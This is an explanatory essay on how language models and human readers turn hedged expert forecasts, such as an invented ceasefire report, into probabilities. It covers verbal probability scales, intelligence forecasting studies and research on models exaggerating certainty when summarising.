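# Using language models to turn hedged expert reports into probabilities

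## The task and the three numbers it can produce

Governments, companies and aid agencies employ experts to judge what is likely to happen, and most of those experts answer in words. An analyst writes that a coup is "very unlikely", or a panel of epidemiologists writes that a second wave "may" follow the first. "Very unlikely" is a verbal probability, a phrase that states how likely something is without a number. Verbal probabilities are a kind of hedge, a word or phrase that limits how firmly a writer makes a claim. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, point out that many forecast users would rather have a number, such as a 70% chance.

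A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read hedged expert reports and return a probability within seconds. But a reader of these reports might reasonably give any of three different kinds of number, and whether an answer is right depends on which kind was requested.

### The ceasefire case

Consider an invented case. Two armed groups have signed a ceasefire, and a foreign ministry must decide whether to fund another year of border monitors. The decision turns on whether the ceasefire will collapse within a year. An embassy has sent Report A:

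> The ceasefire will probably break down before the end of the year. Neither side has pulled its heavy weapons back from the line. We have moderate confidence in this judgment.

Report B comes from a research institute:

> The truce is likely to fail in the next twelve months. The dispute over customs revenue that started the fighting is still unresolved, though we cannot rule out a late settlement.

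The monitors themselves wrote Report C:

> Collapse within the year is somewhat more likely than not. Violations have risen since the spring, which may partly reflect better reporting.

Suppose a careful reader puts Report A at 0.70, Report B at 0.70 and Report C at 0.60, and all three teams had estimated 0.30 before they looked at their evidence. A language model given none of the reports puts the chance of collapse at 0.10.

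In Report A, "moderate confidence" expresses analytic confidence, meaning how good the team thinks its evidence is. It does not directly affect the 0.70, since a team could have moderate confidence in a probability of 0.70 or of 0.05. The word "collapse" matters more because a probability needs a definite event. Stastny and Lehner faced this problem with passages about "widespread" violence, and they illustrated a fix with a question about a clash that kills at least 100 people within one week, including at least ten on each side, before a fixed date. We assume that the three teams have the same definite event in mind. If they do not, their numbers are probabilities of different events and should not be combined.

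### What a report implies, what several imply, and what will happen

The imputed probability is the probability a reader takes a report to imply, whatever the reader believes about the event. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, needed this number to score published forecasts that contained no numerical probabilities. One such forecast, from 2006, gave an Iranian cleric a "fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts. For the study, several people read each document and wrote down a probability for each event, going by the document and not by their personal beliefs. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, use a simpler example in which Sonia believes it is unlikely that it will rain today. The reader estimates how likely Sonia thinks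 rain is, and doesn't need to know anything about the weather to do so.

The own forecast is the reader's own probability for the event, whether the reader is a human or a model. Stastny and Lehner collected both kinds of number from experienced analysts, who gave a personal probability before reading a report, then an imputed one, then a revised personal one. One analyst began at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. This sequence does not have to mean the analyst was confused, because a reader can understand that a report's authors expect an event and still find reasons to doubt it in their account of its causes.

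When there is more than one report, the task can also produce a pooled probability, which combines the reports into one number by a stated rule. The simplest rule, averaging, gives 0.67 for the ceasefire, but it is not obviously the right one. In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2008) imagines a group whose members all put a hypothesis at 70% and asks what the group should believe. If they all have the same information, 70% is a sensible answer. If each has separate private information, and that information alone moved each of them up from 50%, their combined evidence is stronger than any one member's and the answer should be above 70%. If it moved them down from 90%, the answer should be below 70%. The pooled number therefore depends on where the experts started and how much their evidence overlaps, as well as on their current opinions.

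### Priors, likelihood ratios and log odds

The prior is the probability someone holds before taking the evidence in question into account. For the ceasefire teams it is 0.30. We can measure how much the embassy's evidence moved its estimate by converting probabilities to odds, p/(1 − p). The prior of 0.30 becomes odds of 0.43, and the final 0.70 becomes odds of 2.33. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not. Here the ratio is 2.33/0.43, or about 5.4, so the embassy treated its evidence as about 5.4 times as probable ahead of a collapse as ahead of a year in which the truce holds. The same calculation for Report C gives 3.5.

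Log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), turn the multiplication into addition. A probability of 0.50 has log odds of 0, 0.30 has −0.85 and 0.70 has +0.85, so the embassy's evidence adds 1.69. Report B adds another 1.69 and Report C adds 1.25. If the three teams' evidence is independent, meaning that only the outcome links what they saw, the total is −0.85 + 1.69 + 1.69 + 1.25 = 3.79 (after rounding). This is a probability of 0.98, much higher than the average of 0.67, but it depends on that independence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which has a language model estimate likelihood ratios for a Bayesian update, warns that simple multiplication over-counts evidence when the items depend on one another. If all three teams had studied the same satellite photographs, the combined probability would be far below 0.98.

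The model's prior of 0.10 is −2.20 in log odds. If the model reads only Report A and accepts the embassy's view of how strong its evidence is, it adds 1.69 and gets −0.50, a probability of 0.38. This is a good answer if the task is to give the model's own forecast, which can legitimately depend on its prior. If the model read all three reports and their evidence were independent, its own forecast would be 0.92.

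A probability of 0.38 is wrong as a statement of what Report A implies. The embassy wrote that the ceasefire would "probably" break down, but a minister who sees 0.38 will conclude that the embassy expects it to hold. Prior leakage occurs when a model's own belief shifts a number that was meant to state only what the report implies. It can also cause double discounting, because a minister who doubts the embassy's view and lowers the number to allow for that will be discounting a figure the model has already discounted.

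Combining an adviser's opinion with the listener's own prior is an old idea. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, describes a tradition in decision theory in which the listener treats an expert's stated probability as experimental evidence. Within that tradition, *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that, for a single well-calibrated expert and a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply the expert's probability by their own prior. Applied to a yes-or-no event and rescaled so that the two outcomes sum to one, that rule turns 0.70 and 0.10 into 0.21, not 0.38. It gives a lower probability because it treats the whole 0.70 as new evidence, as though the embassy had started from 0.50, whereas the 0.38 takes account of its having started from 0.30.

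The prior in an own forecast doesn't have to come from the model. A ministry could use its own prior, or the historical rate at which ceasefires fail. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit. Its forecasting system computes the prior from past data where a reliable numerical history exists. Otherwise it generally gets the prior from a separate call to the language model that leaves out the evidence, since a prior formed after reading the evidence would count that evidence twice. The model then judges each piece of evidence in isolation, and a fixed formula combines the results, so anyone can remove one item and see how much the forecast changes.

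### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model generates a probability in its answer the same way it generates any other text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns the distribution of language in a very large body of writing, often by predicting each word from the words before it. A second stage refines its behaviour. The finished model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Given Report A and a question, it might make "0.70" the most probable reply, with "0.65" and "0.75" less probable, and the software then picks one. The prompt and the model's weights, which are the stored values set by training, determine how probable each reply is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026)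 calls the knowledge in the weights parametric and the knowledge in the prompt contextual. An instruction to use only the report changes the prompt, but the weights still contain whatever the model learned about ceasefires in general, or this one in particular.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, put the mixture into an equation. They measured how strongly a model favoured each possible answer before and after it was shown a proposed answer. On a log-odds scale, the final preference is the initial preference times a weight, plus a term for the new evidence. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has a weight of one. On arithmetic problems, the models they measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. Those figures may not apply to expert reports, but the equation is useful for thinking about the ceasefire. The model's prior view of the ceasefire should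 have a weight of zero in an imputed probability and one in an own forecast. A model with a weight in between would get both numbers wrong. There is direct evidence on how far models do this with hedged text.

### Asking for the right one

The question "What is the probability that the ceasefire will collapse?" does not specify which number a model should give, and researchers have worded their requests in very different ways. Stastny and Lehner instructed their human readers to "consider only what is written in the analytical product", which is a request for an imputed probability. One of the prompts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), on medical questions, tells the model to start with how common a condition is in the general population and then update on the patient's details. That is a request for an own forecast, and a model that followed it while reading Report A would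 be right to move away from 0.70. A prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is harder to classify. It supplies a set of sources, including expert commentary, and requests a forecast of the event, but it also tells the model not to speculate beyond the material. That instruction could reasonably mean either that the model may use its background knowledge or that it must not.

| Number wanted | A request that specifies it | Answer for the ceasefire |
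|---|---|---|
| Imputed probability | Going only by Report A, how likely do its authors think collapse is? | 0.70 |
| Pooled probability | Combine the readings of A, B and C by this rule, with these assumptions about shared evidence. | 0.67 by averaging; 0.98 from a prior of 0.30 with independent evidence |
| Own forecast | Starting from your own estimate, and using the reports as evidence, how likely is collapse? | 0.92 from a prior of 0.10 with independent evidence |

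### Faithful and still wrong

Suppose the ministry asks for the imputed probability and gets 0.70. This number has fidelity if it matches what the report implies, which the ministry can check on the day the report arrives by giving the same text to several careful readers. Stastny and Lehner argue that if the readers' numbers cluster tightly, their mean fairly reflects the text, whatever its authors privately meant, and that if the numbers scatter widely, the report made no meaningful forecast.

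Calibration, by contrast, is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% probability, about fourteen should happen. This can be checked only once the outcomes of many forecasts are known, so a single ceasefire isn't enough.

The usual score for a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 if the ceasefire collapses and 0.70² = 0.49 if it holds. Someone who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is 0.70 expects to score 0.21 by forecasting 0.70 (seven chances in ten of 0.09, three in ten of 0.49), and 0.25 by forecasting 0.90.

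Stastny and Lehner's data show how much fidelity and calibration can differ. For 24 of their events, the readers' imputed probabilities fell in a band centred on 70%, but only eight of those events (33%) happened. If all 24 forecasts had been exactly 0.70, their Brier score would have been 0.36, worse than answering 0.50 every time. Readers often disagreed about what a report implied, so misreading may explain some of the gap. But if the experts themselves expected too many things to happen, a gap would have remained even with perfect reading. Expert reports are sometimes better calibrated. In the earlier study by Lehner and colleagues, 41 of the 51 events that readers put at about 0.9 happened (80%).

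An unfaithful number can also score well. Suppose a model reads Report A, shifts its answer toward its own forecast of 0.10, and gives the ministry 0.40 as the probability the embassy's report implies. If the ceasefire holds, that answer scores 0.16, which is better than the faithful answer's 0.49. Anyone who judged the two by outcomes alone would prefer the model that misreported the embassy. But the ministry would be worse informed, because it could no longer tell the embassy's judgment from the model's. If events the embassy calls "probable" turned out to happen only a third of the time, the ministry could allow for that in future only if it had a record of what the embassy's reports had implied.

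## How human readers do the job

To check whether a model has interpreted "probably" correctly, a ministry first needs to know how people interpret it. People disagree about such words, which limits how precisely anyone can judge a model's estimate. If careful readers assign the same sentence probabilities anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, a model that gives 0.70 has done well, and it makes little sense to ask whether 0.72 would have been better.

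### Kent's scale

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies told policymakers in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to the wording, answered about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

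Kent and a colleague tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached a number to each of eleven phrases, then gave up because their evidence was too rough to support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable", or its synonym "likely", meant 75%, give or take about 12. Below those came "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

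Kent reserved "possible", along with "may", "might" and "could", for events to which an analyst could not assign odds. On that principle, a reader would not assign a probability to the remark in Report B that "we cannot rule out a late settlement". The remark probably shouldn't lower the 0.70 either, since "likely to fail" already leaves room for a settlement.

Kent also warned against multiplying hedges, which would turn "we believe it likely" into 56% if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%. Writers who add "we believe" are usually being modest and don't intend to change the odds, so he advised reading the "likely" and ignoring the rest.

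Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted the scale. They thought a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense. Kent conceded one of their arguments: there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and a poet who reads "probable" will not notice that the writer chose it to mean 75%.

### Averages are steadier than individuals

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The average probability they assigned to most expressions varied only modestly from study to study, even though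 the studies differed in their instructions and question formats. "Possible" was an exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that phrases built on "probable" were interchangeable with those built on "likely", which supports giving Reports A and B the same 0.70. They also found that "likely" is closer to 50% than "unlikely" is, so reading "unlikely" as one minus the value for "likely" would give a number somewhat too high.

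Individual readers can disagree widely even when their average is steady. Lehner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. For common words, the average of several readers is a reasonable guide to ordinary usage, but a single reader's estimate may be far from it.

### Official scales

Several institutions have since adopted a scale, which Kent was unable to do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out seven steps in its 2015 directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203). NATO uses a five-step scale, which Mandel and Irwin (2021) reproduce in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale, which Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compare with the American one in *Verbal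 probabilities*.

| Phrase | Kent | US intelligence | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 10–40% | below 33% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 60–90% | above 66% |
| Very likely or highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | above 90% | above 90% |

An event with an 85% chance is "likely" on NATO's scale and "very likely" on the US agencies' scale. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" in its reports. To read a report by its official scale, a reader has to know who wrote it and whether the writer was following a scale. The ceasefire reports don't mention one. The US range for "probably" is 55–80%, which fits the 0.70 for Report A. Report C's "somewhat more likely than not" isn't a US or NATO term, but Kent grouped "chances a little better" with even odds, which would put 0.60 at the top of that range.

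Readers don't always use a scale when they have one. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what the probability words in them meant. Wintle and colleagues report that in one of these studies, 21% of best estimates fell inside the official range when readers had no scale, 19% when they could consult a table, and 30% when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. On average, readers took "likely" to mean 54%, but the IPCC defines it as at least 66%. Their interpretations also varied with their beliefs about climate change, so a reader's opinions can affect how they interpret even a single word.

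Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US scale. They gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to the table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. An answer of 1–15% shares 10 points with that range out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

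| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the table opened it. The overlap measure is a little harsh, because it penalises a reader who gives a narrow range well inside the official one. When Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data without that penalty, agreement rose, but the brackets still had an advantage. In their own experiment, with 1,202 people and the NATO scale, a numerical range alone worked as well as the word and the range together, and both worked better than the word alone.

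Experts could remove the need for translation by writing numbers themselves. Brown and Shuford recommended this in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (1973), partly because numbers can be scored. A Canadian intelligence unit added figures such as "1/10" to its verbal judgments for eight years. Its analysts objected at first that the figures would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them. Most institutions still prefer words, so someone has to translate them into probabilities.

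### Why confidence needs its own reading

A report can also express the analysts' confidence in a judgment, which a reader has to keep separate from the probability. According to ODNI, this confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. For example, analysts might give a probability of 0.50 both to a coin landing heads and to a candidate winning a leadership contest in a closed country they know almost nothing about. A single good source could move the second estimate to 0.90, whereas further research on the coin would change nothing. A minister who can wait a month before deciding would want to know whether more research could change the estimate.

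Suppose a reader lowers 0.70 to 0.60 because of the words "moderate confidence" in Report A. The minister sees those words too and may discount the estimate a second time. Lowering the number does more harm when the event is unlikely. If a report gives a coup a probability of 0.05 with moderate confidence, and the reader multiplies by 0.8 to allow for that, the result is 0.04, so weaker evidence has made the reader more certain that there will be no coup.

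ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule follows guidance that a senior official issued in 2013 after policymakers complained that such statements confused them. In a 2019 paper, the National Intelligence University argues that the confusion persists. ODNI's directive never defined the confidence levels, agencies apply different criteria, and most products seem to default to "moderate".

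The two scales are not entirely independent, however. In an example from the same paper, an analyst writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgment. The authors call this nonsensical, presumably because near-certainty requires strong evidence. A reader can therefore use a stated confidence level to notice that an extreme probability looks wrong, but not to work out the right one.

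Some passages give a confidence level and little else. Stastny and Lehner wrote a typical example, in which analysts assess "with moderate confidence" that a country "will be more at risk" of widespread violence. "More at risk" means that the probability has risen, but it doesn't indicate how high the probability is. A reader who answers 0.60 because that sounds "moderate" has mistaken a rating of the evidence for a probability of violence.

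### Asking several readers

Scales don't help much with passages like that, or with a judgment spread over several pages. To handle these, Lehner and colleagues listed every unconditional forecast in a document, keeping close to the original wording. They had several readers estimate the probability the document implied for each event, then averaged the estimates. Other people, who had seen neither the document nor the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened.

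The team tried this on 14 documents containing 237 forecasts. Nine documents came from the private forecasting company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two from declassified US intelligence estimates. Two forecasts about Iraq show how much agreement between readers can vary. For violent resistance by Arab groups in Kirkuk, three readers gave 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, so the average of 0.88 is a fair statement of what the document implied. For whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, the same readers gave 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. Their average is 0.50, but it would be wrong to report that the document predicted even odds. It stated that Turkey was "determined" to eliminate the safe haven, and the readers could not agree on what this implied about success. When readers disagree this much, the result should be recorded as no usable forecast. If a model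 returns a single number, its users won't see this problem unless they ask for a range or run the model several times.

Three people read all 14 documents and agreed reasonably well. Their intraclass correlation was 0.70 on the 201 events for which all three gave a probability. This statistic is 1 when readers give identical numbers and near 0 when they agree no better than chance. Some readers gave consistently higher probabilities than others, with the highest averaging 0.71 and the lowest 0.62. It seems fair to expect a model to come as close to the readers' average as one careful person typically does.

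That test needs a varied set of forecasts. Authors mostly write about things they expect to happen, and 61% of the forecasts the researchers could score had an average reading between 0.7 and 0.9. A model that answered 0.8 every time without reading the forecasts would have been close to the human average on most of them.

Most of the documents were years old, so readers might have known the outcomes and adjusted their readings to match. To check, Lehner and colleagues compared older Stratfor documents with three that people had read at the start of the forecast period. Hindsight should have made readings of the older documents more accurate, but they were slightly less accurate, with a mean absolute error (the average distance between probability and outcome) of 0.38, against 0.31 for the other three. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two sets contained different forecasts.

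### Forty-one intelligence reports

Stastny and Lehner applied the method to current intelligence. They took 99 forecasts covering more than 30 regions from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies. The researchers rewrote 71 of the forecasts as precise questions and left 28 close to the reports' vague wording.

The readers were five experienced analysts, all less expert than the authors. They gave personal probabilities before and after reading, and two imputed probabilities, the second of which allowed for recent events. The same questions were also posted on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where participants traded points instead of money and the share price served as the group's probability.

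The five readers had other duties, and they never all worked on the same question. Seventeen questions had four readers, 26 had three, 40 had two and 16 had only one. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their imputed probabilities differed by 0.5 or more, which is the difference between "unlikely" and "likely". They disagreed this much even though the reports were high-quality and the readers were professionals, so a model that disagrees with one person's reading of such a report has not necessarily made a mistake.

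### The pull of a reader's own views

Because the readers gave their personal probabilities first, Stastny and Lehner could test whether the readers' own views influenced the probabilities they imputed, which is the human version of prior leakage. They averaged the imputed probabilities for each question and checked whether a reader's personal and imputed numbers fell on the same side of that average. For example, if the average is 40%, a reader who personally believes 30% and imputes 20% is on the same side both times, while one who believes 50% and imputes 30% is on opposite sides. If personal views had no influence, the two patterns should be about equally common. The numbers fell on the same side in 129 cases (61%) and on opposite sides in 82 (39%). Stastny and Lehner call the effect small and conclude that the readers did a reasonable job of setting their own views aside.

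Mandel (2019) disagrees in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is …*. He reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own probabilities and those they imputed to the reports, which is large by the usual conventions. He also objects to the order of the questions, because readers had just written down their own forecast on the same 0–100 scale and he thinks it implausible that they could then ignore it.

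The correlation probably overstates the problem. Well-informed readers and well-informed reports will both give high numbers to likely events, so readers' personal numbers would correlate with the numbers they impute to the reports even if every reader were faithful to the text. The 61 to 39 split largely avoids this because it compares people who answered the same question. But it doesn't account for how far each number moved, and a reader who simply favours high numbers, as some in the 2012 study did, would be above average on both even if their belief about the event had no effect on their reading. The evidence supports some influence of personal belief among professionals who were explicitly told to avoid it, but the size of that influence is uncertain. A better experiment would collect the personal and imputed numbers from different people.

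### Did reading the reports help?

The reports influenced the readers more strongly. When readers revised their own probabilities, they moved toward what the report implied in 153 cases and away from it in 37. But the revisions did not reliably improve accuracy. They brought the probability closer to the outcome in 113 cases and further from it in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

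One reason is that the reports' forecasts, as the readers understood them, were not very accurate. Their mean absolute error was 0.416, compared with 0.371 for the readers' own first guesses and 0.302 for the prediction market.

Market traders had access to later news. Questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports, and the researchers compared each reading with the market price on the day the reader submitted it. Stastny and Lehner give two reasons to think that news was not the whole explanation for the market's advantage. The advantage was largest for questions posted within 35 days (0.170) and almost vanished for those posted after more than 50 (0.017), whereas an advantage from news should have grown with time. And when readers adjusted their imputed probabilities for recent events, the error fell only to 0.394. Neither check is conclusive, because the questions with long delays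 may have differed in other ways, and thousands of market participants could know things that five readers did not.

It is also unclear whether the market did better because it pooled many people's forecasts. Mandel calculated that the readers' first forecasts, which each made alone, had a mean Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188. The imputed probabilities scored 0.252, but the study had too few readers per question to separate misreading from the report authors' own errors.

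Readers became more accurate in 32 of the 37 cases in which they moved away from a report's forecast, but in only 72 of the 153 cases in which they moved toward it. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reports contained useful analysis that their forecasts did not reflect, and that an experienced reader could sometimes find it. A system that extracts only the imputed probability would discard that analysis.

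## Shortening reports without changing how certain they sound

Each of the ceasefire reports is a few sentences long, but real expert reports can run to dozens of pages. A ministry may therefore ask an assistant or a language model for a summary and estimate the probability from that. Whoever makes the estimate then never sees the experts' wording. If the summary makes the experts sound surer than they were, the imputed probability will be wrong even if the reader interprets the summary perfectly.

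A summary can change how certain a report sounds while keeping every fact. Suppose a summariser shortens the first sentence of Report A to "The embassy expects the ceasefire to break down this year." The event, deadline and source are still correct, but without "probably" a reader might answer 0.85 instead of 0.70. That would more than double the apparent strength of the embassy's evidence, because moving from the embassy's prior of 0.30 to 0.85 implies a likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 5.4 for a move to 0.70.

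Using a stronger verb also makes a report sound more certain, as when intercepted messages that "suggest" a commander is planning an attack become messages that "show" it. Leaving out a condition can distort the report more. Suppose the research institute had written that the truce is likely to fail if the talks on customs revenue break down. If it gives the truce a 70% chance of collapse when the talks fail and 20% when they succeed, and thinks either result equally likely, its overall probability of collapse is 45%. A summary that leaves out the "if" raises this to 70%.

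A summariser combining several reports can also lose a disagreement between them. "All three reports expect the ceasefire to collapse" is true, but it leaves out that the monitors put the chance only a little above even and had doubts about their own violation figures.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call a change of this kind certainty distortion, and they measured how often language models cause it. They write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text and a model's rewrite of it, the difference is

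δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. A rate of 75% means that certainty changed in three quarters of the rewrites, but it doesn't measure how far a report's probability of 0.40 would move.

Scoring each text separately and subtracting the scores worked badly because older scoring programs gave nearly every text a high score, which left little room to tell a moderately certain sentence from a very certain one. The team therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. The texts were labelled only A and B, and the model judged which one expressed the main finding with more certainty, choosing one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". Because models can favour whichever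 text comes first, the researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order. If both answers favoured the same text, they kept the milder answer. If the answers favoured different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

To check this judge, the researchers had 129 people rate pairs from a set of 240 on the same scale. The raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average rater's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the mean of the other raters' answers, compared with 0.47 for the model's answers. The model therefore predicts the typical reader's impression better than a single reader does, but 0.47 is still a modest correlation, and some of the model's ratings will be wrong.

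### What five models did to hedged sentences

The team gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They had chosen half of the X-ray sentences for containing a hedge or a similar marker. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for a patient. One radiologist wrote "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size", which a model turned into "The heart is a normal size." The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

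| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In the news-style rewrites, Claude and Gemini tended to use openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own "we find" and changed the certainty less often.

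Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences. Random mistakes by the judge would inflate the overall rate of 75%, but they should fall about equally in both directions. The imbalance is therefore better evidence of a real effect than the overall rate.

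The problem was worst for hedged text. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made between half and three-quarters of the scientific sentences that were originally least certain sound more certain.

Belem and colleagues suggest one reason for the lower rates in radiology. A general scientific claim may appear many times in a model's training data, and the model may reproduce a familiar, firmer phrasing, but it has no stock phrasing for a particular patient's lungs. A forecast about a particular ceasefire is more like the X-ray finding, so the lower rates may be the better guide for forecasts, though the study didn't include any.

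A report may be summarized several times as it moves up through a ministry. When the models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, the certainty of the scientific sentences changed mostly in the first rewrite, but the certainty of the radiology sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed.

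As well as sentence rewriting, the researchers tested the models on summarising documents, using 500 academic abstracts and 800 sets of radiology findings. Here the judge first matched each claim in the original with its counterpart in the output. Certainty changed in 15 to 25% of the matched claims from the abstracts, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. For the radiology findings, the rate was only 2 to 5%. These figures exclude any caveat that a model dropped entirely, because it has no counterpart to match. Belem and colleagues call the results initial evidence because they have not yet checked this version of the judge against human raters.

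Larger models still changed the certainty of many sentences. In news-style rewriting, the rate fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 (46%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano (44%). In this task, only a third of the full GPT-5.4's changes made findings sound more certain, and the rest made them sound less certain. A ministry could not correct for the distortion by lowering every probability a little, because its direction depends on the model.

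Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty helped somewhat. With all three, the average rate fell from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news-style rewrites. The instruction about certainty also made upward and downward changes about equally common. This would help someone averaging over hundreds of reports, since the errors would partly cancel, but it is less help to a minister who has one report and cannot tell whether or how its certainty has changed.

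### Claims that grow broader

A summary can also make a claim broader without removing its hedge. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Human coders checked whether each summary turned a finding about particular people into a claim about a whole category, a past result into a present truth, or a description into a recommendation. In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

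Shortening a forecast can broaden its claims in the same ways. "Violations rose in two of the five border districts" might become "violations are rising", or reasons to expect a collapse might become advice to keep the monitors in place.

Across all the models, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of the same abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's.

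Adding the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the prompt nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's count of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people thinking of something more when they try not to, but they did not test this explanation.

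Belem and colleagues, by contrast, found that instructions to be faithful reduced distortion. The two teams' results also differ on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but increased certainty distortion in Belem's. The teams measured different things on different models, so both may be right. A ministry therefore cannot assume that a prompt or setting from either study will work on its own reports.

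In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to broaden claims from their training texts, since human experts also over-generalise. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that two leading models rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did. They warn that models may take unqualified statements to cover more than the writers intended. If so, a system in which one model writes the summary and another reads a number from it could exaggerate at both steps.

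### Whether broader wording is a mistake

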